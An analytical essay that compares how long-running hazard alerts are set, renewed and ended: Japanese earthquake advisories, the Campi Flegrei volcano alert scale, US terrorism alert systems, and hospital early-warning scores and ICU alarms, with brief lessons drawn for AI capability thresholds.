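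Advisories of this kind will almost always look like false alarms. According to ThePrint, the expert panel estimated that a larger earthquake would follow in one of every few hundred cases. The Cabinet Office expects a magnitude 7 earthquake along the trough about once in 15 years, and none of the last seven led to a great one. If the chance is 1 in 300, a great earthquake would follow within a week of such an advisory about once in 4,500 years. The risk of a disaster that could kill hundreds of thousands of people may still justify asking residents to check their water supplies and escape routes, but closing a beach is much harder to justify.

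### Why a time limit suits earthquakes

Under Omori's law, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in proportion to one over the time since the earthquake. On day 10 the rate is about a tenth of what it was on day 1, and on day 100 about a hundredth. The full formula adds a small constant to the time so that the rate is not infinite at the start.

The Cabinet Office counted how many of 103 earthquakes of about magnitude 8 were followed by another great earthquake nearby. There were 6 within three days, 7 within a week and 17 within three years. A daily chance of 2% divided by the number of days since the first earthquake fits these counts fairly well. The chance of a second earthquake between day *a* and day *b* is then 2% × ln(*b*/*a*). For the second week, that is 2% × ln(14/7), or 1.4%.

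| Week after the first great earthquake | Chance of a second that week | Compared with a normal week at the Nankai Trough |
|---|---|---|
| First (from the counts) | 6.8% | 68 times |
| Second | 1.4% | 14 times |
| Third | 0.8% | 8 times |
| Tenth | 0.2% | 2 times |

These figures are rough, since they rest on 17 earthquakes and compare great earthquakes in general with the Nankai Trough. But they explain the time limit well. A day in an evacuation centre disrupts a family's life about as much on day 7 as on day 1, but gives about a seventh of the protection. Eventually the disruption must outweigh the protection, even if nobody learns anything new. This argument fails for a hazard that stays level or grows, as AI capability mostly does.

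Omori's law gives no reason to end the warning on the seventh day rather than any other. The risk is still many times its normal level when the one-week warning ends, which is a good reason to have a second week with a milder warning. The government set the limit by judging how much disruption the remaining risk justified, and it did so in advance, before it was under pressure from a frightened public or impatient hotel owners.

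### The risk that remains

One objection to ending alerts on a set date is that the fault can still rupture afterward. A one-week warning would have covered the second earthquake of 1854 but ended long before the one in 1946. At Parkfield, the anticipated earthquake came when no public warning was in effect. People may also take the end of an alert to mean the danger has passed.

In Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*, USGS geophysicist Morgan Page distinguished a long-term risk "that's always there" from a short-term addition that shrinks every day. The alert is for the short-term addition. At Parkfield, a background chance of 10% a year comes to about 0.08% in any 72 hours, which is too low to justify parking fire engines outside, but the long-term risk does justify building a firehouse that will not collapse. During the 1992 alert, some of the departments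 with safe firehouses brought their engines back inside after the first day, while those with unsafe buildings left them out for all three days.

This reply is convincing only where people have already made permanent preparations. The Japanese white paper likewise describes preparing for earthquakes that come without warning signs as the most effective measure. Fitzpatrick and O'Brien noticed that parents near Parkfield took down the pictures over their children's beds when the alert came. They argued that in a region properly ready for earthquakes, those pictures would already have been bolted to the wall.

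## Alert levels that stayed raised for years: Campi Flegrei and the US terrorism colour code

Japan can end an earthquake advisory after a week because the extra risk shrinks quickly. At Campi Flegrei, a volcano on the western side of Naples, the ground has been rising since 2005 and nobody knows when it will stop. Italy raised the volcano's alert from green to yellow in 2012, and it was still yellow in August 2026, the day after the area's strongest earthquake in decades. The US government kept its colour-coded terrorism alert at yellow or higher from 2002 until 2011, when it abolished the system.

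### A volcano with four colours

Campi Flegrei is a caldera, a broad hollow left by huge eruptions, and part of it lies under the sea. According to *Phlegraean Fields*, from Italy's Civil Protection Department, the volcano last erupted in 1538, after about 3,000 quiet years. The ground rose by up to 19 metres in the two years before that eruption. The eruption then built a hill 130 metres high within days. About 500,000 people live in the red zone, the area that avalanches of hot gas and ash could reach.

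The ground can also rise a long way without an eruption, in a slow movement that volcanologists call *bradyseism*. At Campi Flegrei it rose by more than three metres in total during two crises, in 1970–72 and 1982–84, which also brought thousands of earthquakes. The authorities moved people out of Pozzuoli's historic centre and rehoused them on the edge of town. No eruption followed, and the ground sank for about 20 years.

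In October 2025 Italy revised its alert scale, keeping the four colours but splitting yellow and orange each in two. The table combines the Civil Protection Department's *Table of alert levels for the activity status of the Phlegraean Fields* (2025) with its *Table outlining the key actions to implement during the operational phases* (2025).

| Colour | State of the volcano | Earthquakes | Chance of an eruption | How long it may last | Main measures |
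|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Quiescent | Mostly none | Very low | Not definable | Monitor, plan, inform the public |
| Yellow | Low unrest | Sporadic and weak | Low | Not definable | Monitor more closely, review plans, train staff |
| Yellow | Medium unrest | Frequent, now and then of magnitude 4 to 4.5 | Medium-low | Not definable | The same, with still closer monitoring and drills |
| Orange | High unrest | Very frequent, repeatedly of magnitude 4 to 4.5 | Medium | Weeks, months or years | Declare a national emergency, evacuate hospitals and prisons, restrict tourism, support people who choose to leave |
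| Orange | Very high unrest | Magnitude 4.5 to 5 | Medium-high | Weeks, months or years | Carry out all these plans across the red zone |
| Red | Pre-eruptive | Very frequent, up to magnitude 5 | Very high | Hours or days | Evacuate everyone from the red zone |

The Civil Protection Department and the Campania region declare the alert colour together, after the department hears from the institutes that monitor the volcano and from the Major Risks Commission, a national panel of experts. The measures belong to separate "operational phases", and only the prime minister can declare the phases for orange and red, according to the department's *The National Emergency Planning for volcanic risk in the Phlegraean Fields*.

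In principle, the department can announce that the volcano has become more restless without ordering any hospital to evacuate. But a move to orange normally triggers the first evacuations, as Blitz quotidiano's *Campi Flegrei, cosa cambia con l'allerta arancione* explained, so the two decisions are hard to separate.

The alert has no end date, but it is reviewed on a schedule. In the January 2024 version of its planning page, the department described a monthly review and a formal confirmation of the colour every six months. If the experts see no reason for a change, yellow continues. Fabrizio Curcio, then head of the department, told Blitz quotidiano that the situation would stay as it was until the Commission gave different signals.

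### What changed under yellow

The ground at Pozzuoli rose 163.5 centimetres between 2005 and the end of March 2026, according to the Civil Protection Department's *The current crisis* (2026). Figures in the *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the Osservatorio Vesuviano, which monitors the volcano, imply a further rise of about 9 centimetres by 6 December. The rate has varied from more than 30 millimetres a month at times to about 25 in the observatory's bulletin for late November 2025 and about 10 from February 2026.

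Meanwhile, each year's largest earthquake was stronger than the previous year's. The table shows what the authorities did in the months after the main shocks, though they had already planned some of this work.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | What the authorities did next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | 4.2 | Issued an emergency decree in October, with €52.2 million |
| 20 May 2024 | 4.4 | Began to revise the alert scale; held drills in June and October |
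| 13 March 2025 | 4.4 | Mobilised the national civil protection service the same day |
| 30 June 2025 | 4.6 | Adopted the new alert scale in October; held another drill in November |
| 31 July 2026 | 4.7 | Published a decree in November with €1 billion over ten years |

9Colonne, an Italian news agency, reported the budget for 2023, and the Civil Protection Department's *Bradyseism in the Phlegraean Fields* describes the mobilisation. *Bradisismo, pubblicato il Decreto Campi Flegrei* (Montagna, 2026) reports that the latest decree also provides housing grants and a special commissioner until 2036. The commissioner's ten-year term suggests that the government doesn't expect the problem to end soon.

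The July 2026 shock was the strongest that instruments have recorded in the current crisis, according to Sky TG24's *Campi Flegrei, possono arrivare scosse più forti?* (2026). The two largest shocks of the 1980s crisis both had a magnitude of 4.01. By the usual conversion from magnitude to energy, the July shock released roughly ten times as much energy as either of them. LaPresse's *Terremoto ai Campi Flegrei, concluso lo sciame sismico* (2026) reported that it forced 144 families out of their homes.

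Yet when the earthquake struck, the ground was rising at less than half the speed of the previous autumn. The volcano would have seemed to be getting worse to someone watching only the earthquakes, and calming down to someone watching only the uplift. A single alert colour can't show both trends, so the observatory's bulletins matter a great deal.

In the week to 6 December 2026, the observatory recorded 101 earthquakes, none above magnitude 2.2. Gas was escaping from the ground faster at one site, and measurements from a second station nearby had begun to confirm the increase. The observatory saw nothing to suggest a significant change in the short term. It publishes figures like these every week, whether or not the colour changes, so residents can follow what is happening while the level stays yellow. For most of 2026, readers of Google's model cards could not follow a tripped indicator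 in this way.

### The work done inside the level

The authorities' most useful addition was probably a separate plan for the ground movement itself. The colours indicate how close the volcano is to erupting, but the harm so far has come from earthquakes. Regione Campania's *Campi Flegrei*, a leaflet for residents, describes three scenarios of increasing damage to buildings and infrastructure. It also describes an inner area with more than 33,000 inhabitants.

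The Civil Protection Department's *Q&A about volcanic risk and bradyseism in the Phlegraean Fields* says that inner area would be evacuated if ground movement and earthquakes became strong enough to cause serious structural damage and essential services also broke down. The authorities could therefore evacuate part of Pozzuoli because its buildings are unsafe, without announcing that an eruption is near. With only the four colours, they would have had to use an eruption alert for a different danger.

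In February 2024 the government also approved a plan to survey how vulnerable the area's buildings are. L'Unione Sarda's *Campi Flegrei, Musumeci* reported 15,000 buildings and 85,000 residents in the area.

The authorities held a national drill in 2019, three more drills in 2024 and another in November 2025. In the October 2024 drill, they rehearsed moving from yellow to orange and then to red, according to ISPRA (2024), Italy's environmental research institute. Residents can enter their address in an online map to find where to wait for a bus and which Italian region would take them in.

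The drills matter because the plan for a full evacuation has little slack. It allows 72 hours: 12 to prepare, 48 to move people out and 12 to deal with problems. But the red level may last only hours or days. If red came a day before the eruption, officials would have a third of the planned time to evacuate everyone, including hospital patients and prisoners if they had not been moved at orange. The 2025 scale also lets officials go straight from yellow to red if the volcano changes suddenly, which is sensible, but they would then have to do the work planned for orange during the full evacuation.

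In these respects Italy used its long alert well, though it started late. In the first eleven years of yellow, the authorities redrew the danger zones, planned evacuation routes and held one national drill. The building survey, the separate plan for ground movement and most of the money came after the earthquakes of autumn 2023, when the ground had been rising for 18 years. The earthquakes prompted this work, rather than any rule about how long an alert may stay on. The authorities could have surveyed the buildings a decade earlier, because doing so doesn't depend on knowing whether the volcano will erupt.

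Revising the scale was also slow. The Major Risks Commission asked for the revision on 29 May 2024, nine days after the magnitude 4.4 shock, according to the Civil Protection Department's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività* (2025). A working group finished a proposal in January 2025. In March the Commission suggested splitting the yellow and orange levels to show how far the volcano was from equilibrium. The department adopted the new scale on 30 October, 17 months after the request.

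The split was still useful, because yellow had come to cover everything from slight changes in the gas to earthquakes felt across Naples. On the new scale the volcano is at "medium unrest", the upper half of yellow, so the department can now announce a deterioration or an improvement without changing the colour. This also gives the department a step between leaving the alert unchanged and evacuating hospitals.

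### Whether to go to orange

The alert came closest to changing in late 2023. ANSA's *Level of alert in Campi Flegrei may have to be raised* (2023) reported that the Commission had told the government to prepare for a possible quick move above yellow. New research had strengthened the evidence that magma deep underground was causing the uplift. The Commission kept the alert at yellow because it had no proof that the magma was rising.

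That reason is clear, and new measurements could overturn it. The reasons it gave in March 2024, two months before the magnitude 4.4 shock, were weaker. According to Cronache della Campania's *Campi Flegrei, the alert remains yellow* (2024), the uplift was within the caldera's natural long-term range, and the earthquakes and gas emissions were within the values of the recent past. But the recent past was also a time of unrest. If each year's activity becomes the standard for the next, a volcano can get steadily more dangerous without ever looking unusual.

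The present colour fits the 2025 scale a little awkwardly. The scale lists earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 to 5 under "very high unrest", the upper half of orange. Campi Flegrei had one of magnitude 4.6 in June 2025 and one of 4.7 in July 2026, and taken alone, both belong at orange.

Yellow is a reasonable choice. The scale also depends on the uplift and the gas, and the uplift had slowed by 2026. One large earthquake a year is hardly frequent, and the measured magnitudes are uncertain by 0.3 either way. Andrea Billi of Italy's National Research Council told Sky TG24 that the July earthquake did not by itself indicate an imminent eruption, though he could not rule out a stronger earthquake. But the table has no rule for how many indicators must agree, or for how long, before the colour should change, so an outsider can make a decent case for either colour.

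*Campi Flegrei, esperto avverte* (Limoncelli, 2026) reported a gloomier view from Giuseppe De Natale, a former director of the observatory. Speaking personally, De Natale said that pressure inside the volcano had been growing since 1950, that this raised the risk of both an eruption and stronger earthquakes, and that the area needed urgent work. Someone could accept all of this and still prefer yellow, since much of the urgent work concerns buildings and can go ahead at any alert level.

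The main argument against orange is the disruption it would cause. Even its first step includes a national emergency and the evacuation of hospitals and prisons, and the department estimates that the level could last for years. Long periods of unrest at calderas often end without an eruption. In Pozzuoli, the authorities emptied the old quarter of Rione Terra in the 1970s and the historic centre in the 1980s, and the volcano did not erupt either time. The damage in the 1980s was real, so moving people out was not a mistake. But those who lost their homes in the old centre had to rebuild their lives elsewhere, and an official who proposes doing this again to many more people will want strong evidence.

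When raising the alert level is this expensive, officials will delay it for as long as they can justify. A smaller first step, such as moving only the patients who would take longest to evacuate, would be easier to take early and to reverse.

### How often volcano alerts come in time

*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) assessed how well alert levels reflected unrest before 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. Winson and colleagues classed the alerts as missed in 75 cases (39%) and accurate in only 19%.

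This is a good reason not to lower an alert just because people are tired of it. A volcano observatory that goes back to green after years without an eruption risks adding to the misses. The researchers thought it would help to have moderately good instruments on more volcanoes and to estimate probabilities during a crisis. Campi Flegrei has 39 satellite-positioning stations tracking the ground, so a lack of instruments is presumably less likely to cause a surprise there than at most volcanoes. But it last erupted in 1538, so nobody has observed the last weeks before one of its eruptions with modern instruments.

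Winson and colleagues also calculated that the share of accurate alerts rises from 19% to 55% if every alert without an eruption counts as appropriate. This definition has some merit, because an alert level describes the state of a volcano, and the unrest is real even if no eruption follows. But it also means that the yellow alert at Campi Flegrei, unlike the short alerts at Parkfield, can't turn out to be wrong, since it counts as appropriate even if the volcano never erupts. For an alert that stays on for 14 years, it makes more sense to ask whether people used the time well than whether the alert was accurate.

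### Five colours, two of them never used

The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The government never lowered it to green or blue, so in effect it defaulted to yellow, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* pointed out. When an alert cannot drop below a raised level, knowing that it is raised gives people no information about the current threat.

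The alert level for aviation also stayed raised for years. In 2006, after the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain to the United States, the US government raised the level for flights to red and then lowered it to orange. Three years later it had not changed again, according to the Associated Press (2009). On 2 November 2010, more than four years after the plot was discovered, the Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

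In 2009 the department asked a task force of 17 mayors, governors, police executives and security experts from both parties to review the system. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes the task force's finding of public indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence". This looks like alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after hearing many that need no action.

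The length of the alert was not the only cause of lost confidence in the colour code. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* (2005) blamed poor coordination and inconsistent messages. *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a university library's summary, says critics had also complained that the system was a political tool.

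In management advice published by Security Debrief, the task force told the department to establish criteria for issuing an alert or changing the threat level, a procedure for applying them to new information, and a procedure for giving the public the supporting facts. It also found that the system had no dedicated staff to manage a crisis. Without written criteria for yellow, nobody can show that yellow is no longer justified. An official who lowers the level therefore takes a personal risk that leaving it at yellow would avoid, because everyone will remember who lowered it if an attack follows.

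The task force thought the warning system had "enduring merit", but it recommended three levels in place of five and suggested that the normal level should be lower than yellow. It also distinguished between the public and institutions. The colours had some use for institutions, because police forces and agencies had procedures tied to them. Most other people had no such procedures, so a person in Ohio who heard that the national level was yellow could not look up a street address, find a waiting area or practise a response.

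Part of this difference comes from the hazards. Campi Flegrei's red zone has borders, while a terrorist might strike anywhere. The observatory can publish its measurements, but an intelligence agency that published its evidence would help the people it was watching. The US government therefore could not have copied the Italian approach exactly, but it could have reserved the colours for institutions that had procedures to follow and spoken to the public only when it had something for people to do.

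### Alerts that expire, and bulletins that come back

The National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the colours in 2011, came close to that. It began with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and close at hand. Each alert expires automatically after a stated period, but the department may extend it if new information comes in or the threat changes, according to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*.

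This meant that an alert ended if nobody made a decision, whereas under the colour code it had stayed on. But the department set the bar for issuing an alert so high that it issued none in more than four years, as AMWA, an association of American water utilities, noted in December 2015. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis on both systems, described the new one as silent since its inception. The department still had no way to warn people about a general threat.

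So in December 2015 it added a third product, the *bulletin*, for broad trends that did not warrant an alert. Chemical Facility Security News (2015) reported that the first one concerned people inspired by terrorist groups over the internet who might attack with little notice. The bulletin was due to expire on 16 June 2016.

The department then renewed it again and again:

| Bulletin | Date | Reason given |
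|---|---|---|
| First | 16 December 2015 | A "new phase" in the global threat |
| Second | June 2016 | |
| Third | 15 November 2016 | Concern about homegrown extremists; basic assessment unchanged |
| Fourth | 15 May 2017 | "Persistent threat" from homegrown terrorists |
| Fifth | Late 2017 | |
| Sixth or later | 9 May 2018 | Continuing threats from homegrown terrorists and extremists abroad |

The dates and reasons for the 2016 bulletins come from DHS's list. The reasons for the fourth and fifth bulletins, and the date of the fourth, come from American Security Today. The date of the fifth follows from the expiry of the fourth on 9 November 2017. Security Sales & Integration's *DHS Reissues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* reported the renewal of May 2018. DHS issued another bulletin in July 2019, according to the cybersecurity company Red Sky Alliance (2019).

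That makes at least five renewals in less than two and a half years, with little or no gap between them. Each bulletin had an end date, but anyone who checked the website on an ordinary day would have found one in force, just as they would once have found the level at yellow. The clearest example is the renewal of November 2016, which the department justified by writing that its "basic assessment of the global threat environment has not changed", even though it had promised to extend its formal alerts only for new information or an evolving threat.

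Serial renewal is still better than an alert with no end date. Every six months or so, the head of the department had to decide to continue the warning and give the public a reason. If everyone had lost interest, the bulletin would have expired without anyone taking the blame for lowering it. The public could also compare successive bulletins and see how little had changed, which they couldn't do when the alert was only the colour yellow.

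But an expiry date only forces officials to make a decision, and the easiest decision is to renew the same warning. In May 2017 John Kelly, then Secretary of Homeland Security, extended the bulletin for six months while describing "a generational fight against terrorist groups". If Kelly was right, the threat would outlast dozens of such bulletins, and renewing them would not give the public anything new to do. By May 2017 the authorities at Campi Flegrei had redrawn the evacuation zones, even though their alert had no expiry date.

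## Hospital early-warning scores and monitor alarms

In British hospitals, each level of the alert system for sick patients requires a specific response within a set time. When a patient's score reaches 5, a nurse has to call a clinician competent to assess acutely ill people, and that clinician should arrive within an hour. Some patients' normal condition would keep them on alert permanently, so doctors have had to decide when to change a threshold and who may change it.

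### From vital signs to a deadline

The hospitals use the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the current version, NEWS2. The college, a professional body for doctors, launched the score in 2012 because hospitals were using many different scoring systems, and staff who moved between wards could misread a score.

A nurse takes six measurements and gives each 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from the healthy range. The measurements include oxygen saturation, which is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, and systolic pressure, which is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. Patients who need extra oxygen get 2 more points.

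| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
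| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The total determines the response. The next table combines the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) with the response times the college added in its *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020).

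| Score | Minimum frequency of checks | Who must respond | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Nobody | |
| 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse, who decides whether to check more often or call for help | No set time |
| 3 points on any one measurement | Every hour | The patient's medical team | No set time |
| 5–6 | Every hour | A clinician competent to assess acutely ill patients | Within 60 minutes |
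| 7 or more | Continuously (2017), or every 30 minutes at first (2020) | A team with critical care skills | Within 30 minutes; a senior clinician within 60 if the patient is no better |

In the last row, the response gets stronger if the patient fails to improve, even if the score does not rise. Google's framework has no such step for an alert that stays on.

The response times apply only to a score that is "new for the patient". The clinician who responds must record when the call came, when they responded, what they found, what treatment they plan and the score at which staff should call again. A patient whose score stays at 6 all week therefore doesn't need an urgent visit from a doctor every hour.

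The college also decided in advance what staff should do when unsure. If nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is new, they must assume that it is. If a nurse has the right equipment but cannot get a reading, staff should respond immediately. A nurse who thinks the score understates or overstates the danger must call someone more senior. Anyone who decides not to act on a score should record the reason.

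### One patient over a day

Suppose a patient comes into hospital with a chest infection and remains fully alert throughout. The points for each reading are in brackets.

| Time | Breaths | Saturation | Extra oxygen | Systolic pressure | Pulse | Temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 18 (0) | 95% (1) | No (0) | 128 (0) | 94 (1) | 37.9 (0) | 2 |
| 13:00 | 22 (2) | 94% (1) | No (0) | 118 (0) | 104 (1) | 38.4 (1) | 5 |
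| 16:00 | 24 (2) | 94% (1) | Yes (2) | 108 (1) | 114 (2) | 38.6 (1) | 9 |
| 22:00 | 20 (0) | 96% (0) | Yes (2) | 114 (0) | 98 (1) | 37.8 (0) | 3 |

At 08:00 a nurse assesses the patient and must check again by 14:00. At 13:00 the patient scores 5, so a clinician should come by 14:00, and the nurse must check every hour and ask whether this could be sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At 16:00 the critical care team has 30 minutes to arrive, and a senior clinician should come by 17:00 if the patient is no better. By 22:00 the patient is back to checks every four to six hours.

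No single reading at 13:00 is alarming, but their combined score is high enough to trigger the alert. Two of the nine points at 16:00 are for the extra oxygen, because a patient who needs it is at greater risk than one who doesn't. The alert therefore doesn't clear merely because oxygen has improved one of the readings.

But the score gives the same 2 points for any amount of oxygen. A patient who needs 2 litres a minute at noon and 15 litres by evening can keep the same score while getting much worse. This became a serious problem with COVID-19. The college's web page *The National Early Warning Score* tells staff to call a competent clinician whenever a COVID-19 patient needs more oxygen, and to check the patient at least every hour until that clinician has reviewed them.

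Google had a similar problem when Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of its 12 hard hacking challenges, so the indicator could rise only slightly further. The college left the score unchanged and added a second trigger based on a quantity that could still rise.

### Whether the score helps patients

The evidence that the score predicts trouble is good. Some of its developers compared it with 33 other scores on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 admissions to a British hospital. It was the best at identifying patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or go unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours. Independent researchers have since found that it works well elsewhere. In 20 Scottish emergency departments, 5.5% of sepsis patients with a first score of 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those with 5 or 6 and 27.6% of those with 9 or more.

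Accurate predictions do not show that using the score saves lives, because a hospital could predict every death and prevent none if the doctors came too late or had no treatment to offer. The Royal College of Physicians wrote in 2017 that evidence of better outcomes was "beginning to emerge", but it also asked for more research on the score's effect on patients. When it developed the score, it had noticed that if hospitals respond differently to the same number, researchers can't tell whether a bad result comes from the score or from the response. The same difficulty applies to AI alerts, since each company has its own thresholds and response.

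The college has changed a trigger when the evidence was against it. Originally, 3 points on any one measurement triggered the same response as a total score of 5. An analysis of a large set of patient records found that escalating care for these single extreme readings would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more bad outcomes, so in 2017 the college reduced the response to them. It published both figures, so others could challenge the decision.

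### How often a high score brings a doctor

NHS England requires acute hospitals to use NEWS2, but this does not guarantee that anyone will come when a patient's score is high. In *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) studied the respiratory unit of a large hospital trust in Nottingham. They read the case notes for 765 admissions from the second half of 2019 to find every urgent medical review outside office hours.

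Staff recorded 35,991 complete sets of observations in those hours, and 8,971 of them, about a quarter, scored 5 or more. Only 586 of these, or 6.5%, led to an urgent review by a doctor.

Some of this may be a serious failure, but the figure counts scores rather than episodes of illness. A patient with a score of 6 should have a check every hour, so one bad night can produce a dozen high scores and need only one visit. Each admission in the data averaged about 12 high scores and fewer than one urgent review for a high score. Experienced nurses also filtered the alerts before they reached a doctor, and could cancel one if the patient already had a treatment plan.

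The same arithmetic explains two figures in the college's report that seem to conflict. The report estimates that about 5% of patients in an acute medical admissions area will have a score of 5 or more, and that about 20% of observation sets in a large hospital may reach 5. If staff check 5 patients in 100 every hour and the other 95 every six hours, those 5 patients produce 24% of the observations. A good response to an alert includes more testing, which produces more alerts, so the number of alerts is a poor measure of the level of danger.

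Nurses in Nottingham seem to have responded mainly to change. Among patients on the most oxygen, a set of observations had a 16.0% chance of leading to a review if the patient's need had just risen, compared with 4.7% if it was stable. Nurses also paid attention to single extreme readings, which the college had downgraded. At a total score of 4, a review followed 4.7% of the time if one measurement had scored 3 points, compared with 0.7% if none had.

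Doctors changed the treatment in 57.6% of the reviews, but in only 38% when the score was exactly 5, a lower rate than for scores on either side. Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses may have made many of the calls at a score of 5 because the protocol required it, rather than because they were worried. Nurses also called a doctor 101 times for patients with scores below 5, so the threshold alone would have missed about 15% of the urgent reviews.

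The study cannot show how many of the patients without a review should have had one. Some were dying and had already had all the treatment that doctors could usefully give. The sample came from one specialty in one hospital trust and included only patients for whom staff had recorded at least one task about deterioration, so other wards may have far fewer high scores.

### The patient who is always on alert

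Some people with chronic lung disease live with a low blood oxygen saturation that would alarm doctors in other patients. In some patients, most often those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the lungs do not clear enough carbon dioxide, a condition called hypercapnic respiratory failure. Too much extra oxygen can make their carbon dioxide rise dangerously, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88% to 92%.

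Under the 2012 version of the score, such a patient with a saturation of 90% on extra oxygen got 3 points for the saturation and 2 for the oxygen. The total of 5 was the threshold for an urgent call, even though the saturation was exactly where the doctors wanted it. The Royal College of Physicians accepted that 5 might be the right score when the patient first arrived, but staff had no way to reset the chart after a doctor had checked the patient and confirmed the target.

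Staff could also clear the alert in a dangerous way, by turning up the oxygen. When the saturation reached 96%, the score fell from 5 to 2, even though the patient's carbon dioxide might be rising. Critics warned the college that the score could encourage this. Anyone who writes rules for a standing alert should identify the easiest way to clear it and ask whether that would help.

NEWS2 therefore has a second scale for oxygen saturation. The table gives the points on each scale for a patient on extra oxygen, leaving out the 2 points for the oxygen itself.

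| Saturation on extra oxygen | Points on Scale 1 | Points on Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 3 | 3 |
| 86% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 |
| 94% | 1 | 1 |
| 97% | 0 | 3 |

Scale 2 is more lenient about low saturation and stricter about high saturation. Turning up the oxygen no longer clears the alert, and a saturation above 92% sets off a new one.

Staff may use Scale 2 only if a blood gas test, during this hospital stay or an earlier one, has confirmed that the patient has hypercapnic respiratory failure. A competent clinician must make the decision and record it in the patient's notes, and staff must cross out the other scale on the chart. The changed threshold applies only to that patient.

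Some patients with chronic respiratory failure still score points for low oxygen on either scale. For them, the Royal College of Physicians recommends an individual threshold for calling for help, which a competent clinician sets at the first assessment and reviews every day. Google, by contrast, can raise its alert threshold without setting a date to review the change.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, says hospitals must check every adult patient at least every 12 hours, unless someone senior decides otherwise for an individual patient.

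The college is much less flexible about the score itself. Some hospital staff told it they wanted to change the thresholds because the score was sometimes too sensitive. It replied that hospitals could decide how to respond to a score, but that a score with different thresholds would no longer be NEWS, and the studies of NEWS would no longer apply to it. An AI company that finds its alert too sensitive can likewise change how it responds to the alert and keep the measurement the same, so that results remain comparable from year to year.

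### When staff use the wrong scale

Hospitals often break these rules. The Royal College of Physicians acknowledged in 2020 that staff often put COPD patients on Scale 2 without evidence of hypercapnic respiratory failure. Staff sometimes made this decision without the people qualified to make it, and they commonly failed to document it.

The error can hide a serious illness. A COPD patient without hypercapnic respiratory failure might have an oxygen saturation of 89% on room air, a breathing rate of 22 a minute and otherwise normal readings. This patient scores 5 on Scale 1, so a clinician should come within an hour. On Scale 2 the score is 2, which calls only for a nurse's assessment and another check in four to six hours.

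The opposite mistake is also dangerous. If staff leave a patient who needs Scale 2 on Scale 1, a saturation of 97% on extra oxygen scores only 2 points, both for the oxygen. On Scale 2 the same reading would score 5, and someone would turn the oxygen down.

So clinicians tend to apply an exception to patients who only resemble those it was meant for, even when it has clear medical criteria, a named decision-maker and a written record. They can easily see COPD on a patient's record, but they need a blood test to confirm hypercapnic respiratory failure. An AI company might make the same mistake if it raised a threshold for a good reason in one domain, then used the same reasoning to raise it in another without repeating the tests.

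There was also little evidence for Scale 2 when the college introduced it. In 2019, *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale* reported that researchers had tested it in only one group of ward patients, using old records, and that the results did not support it. Others questioned that study's design and whether its patients had the right diagnosis. The case for Scale 2 therefore rested largely on what doctors know about oxygen and carbon dioxide, a respectable basis but a weaker one than a trial.

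*Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to improve the score, lists the score's reliance on "normal" physiological values among its limitations. A fixed threshold works best for people whose usual values are near the average.

### Two and a half million alarms

A nurse fills in a chart every few hours, but bedside monitors in intensive care measure continuously and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit.

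Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, which was 187 a day for each occupied bed, or roughly one every eight minutes.

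Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. They looked at the full heart trace and, where necessary, at blood pressure and other signals. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the leads, produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, which could distort the average. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too, so the main finding does not depend on that patient.

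Many of the true alarms needed no action either. The monitors correctly detected 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, not counting those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each attack. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so a monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have been much too slow. Drew and colleagues suggested waiting 10 seconds, which would have removed 85% of these true alarms.

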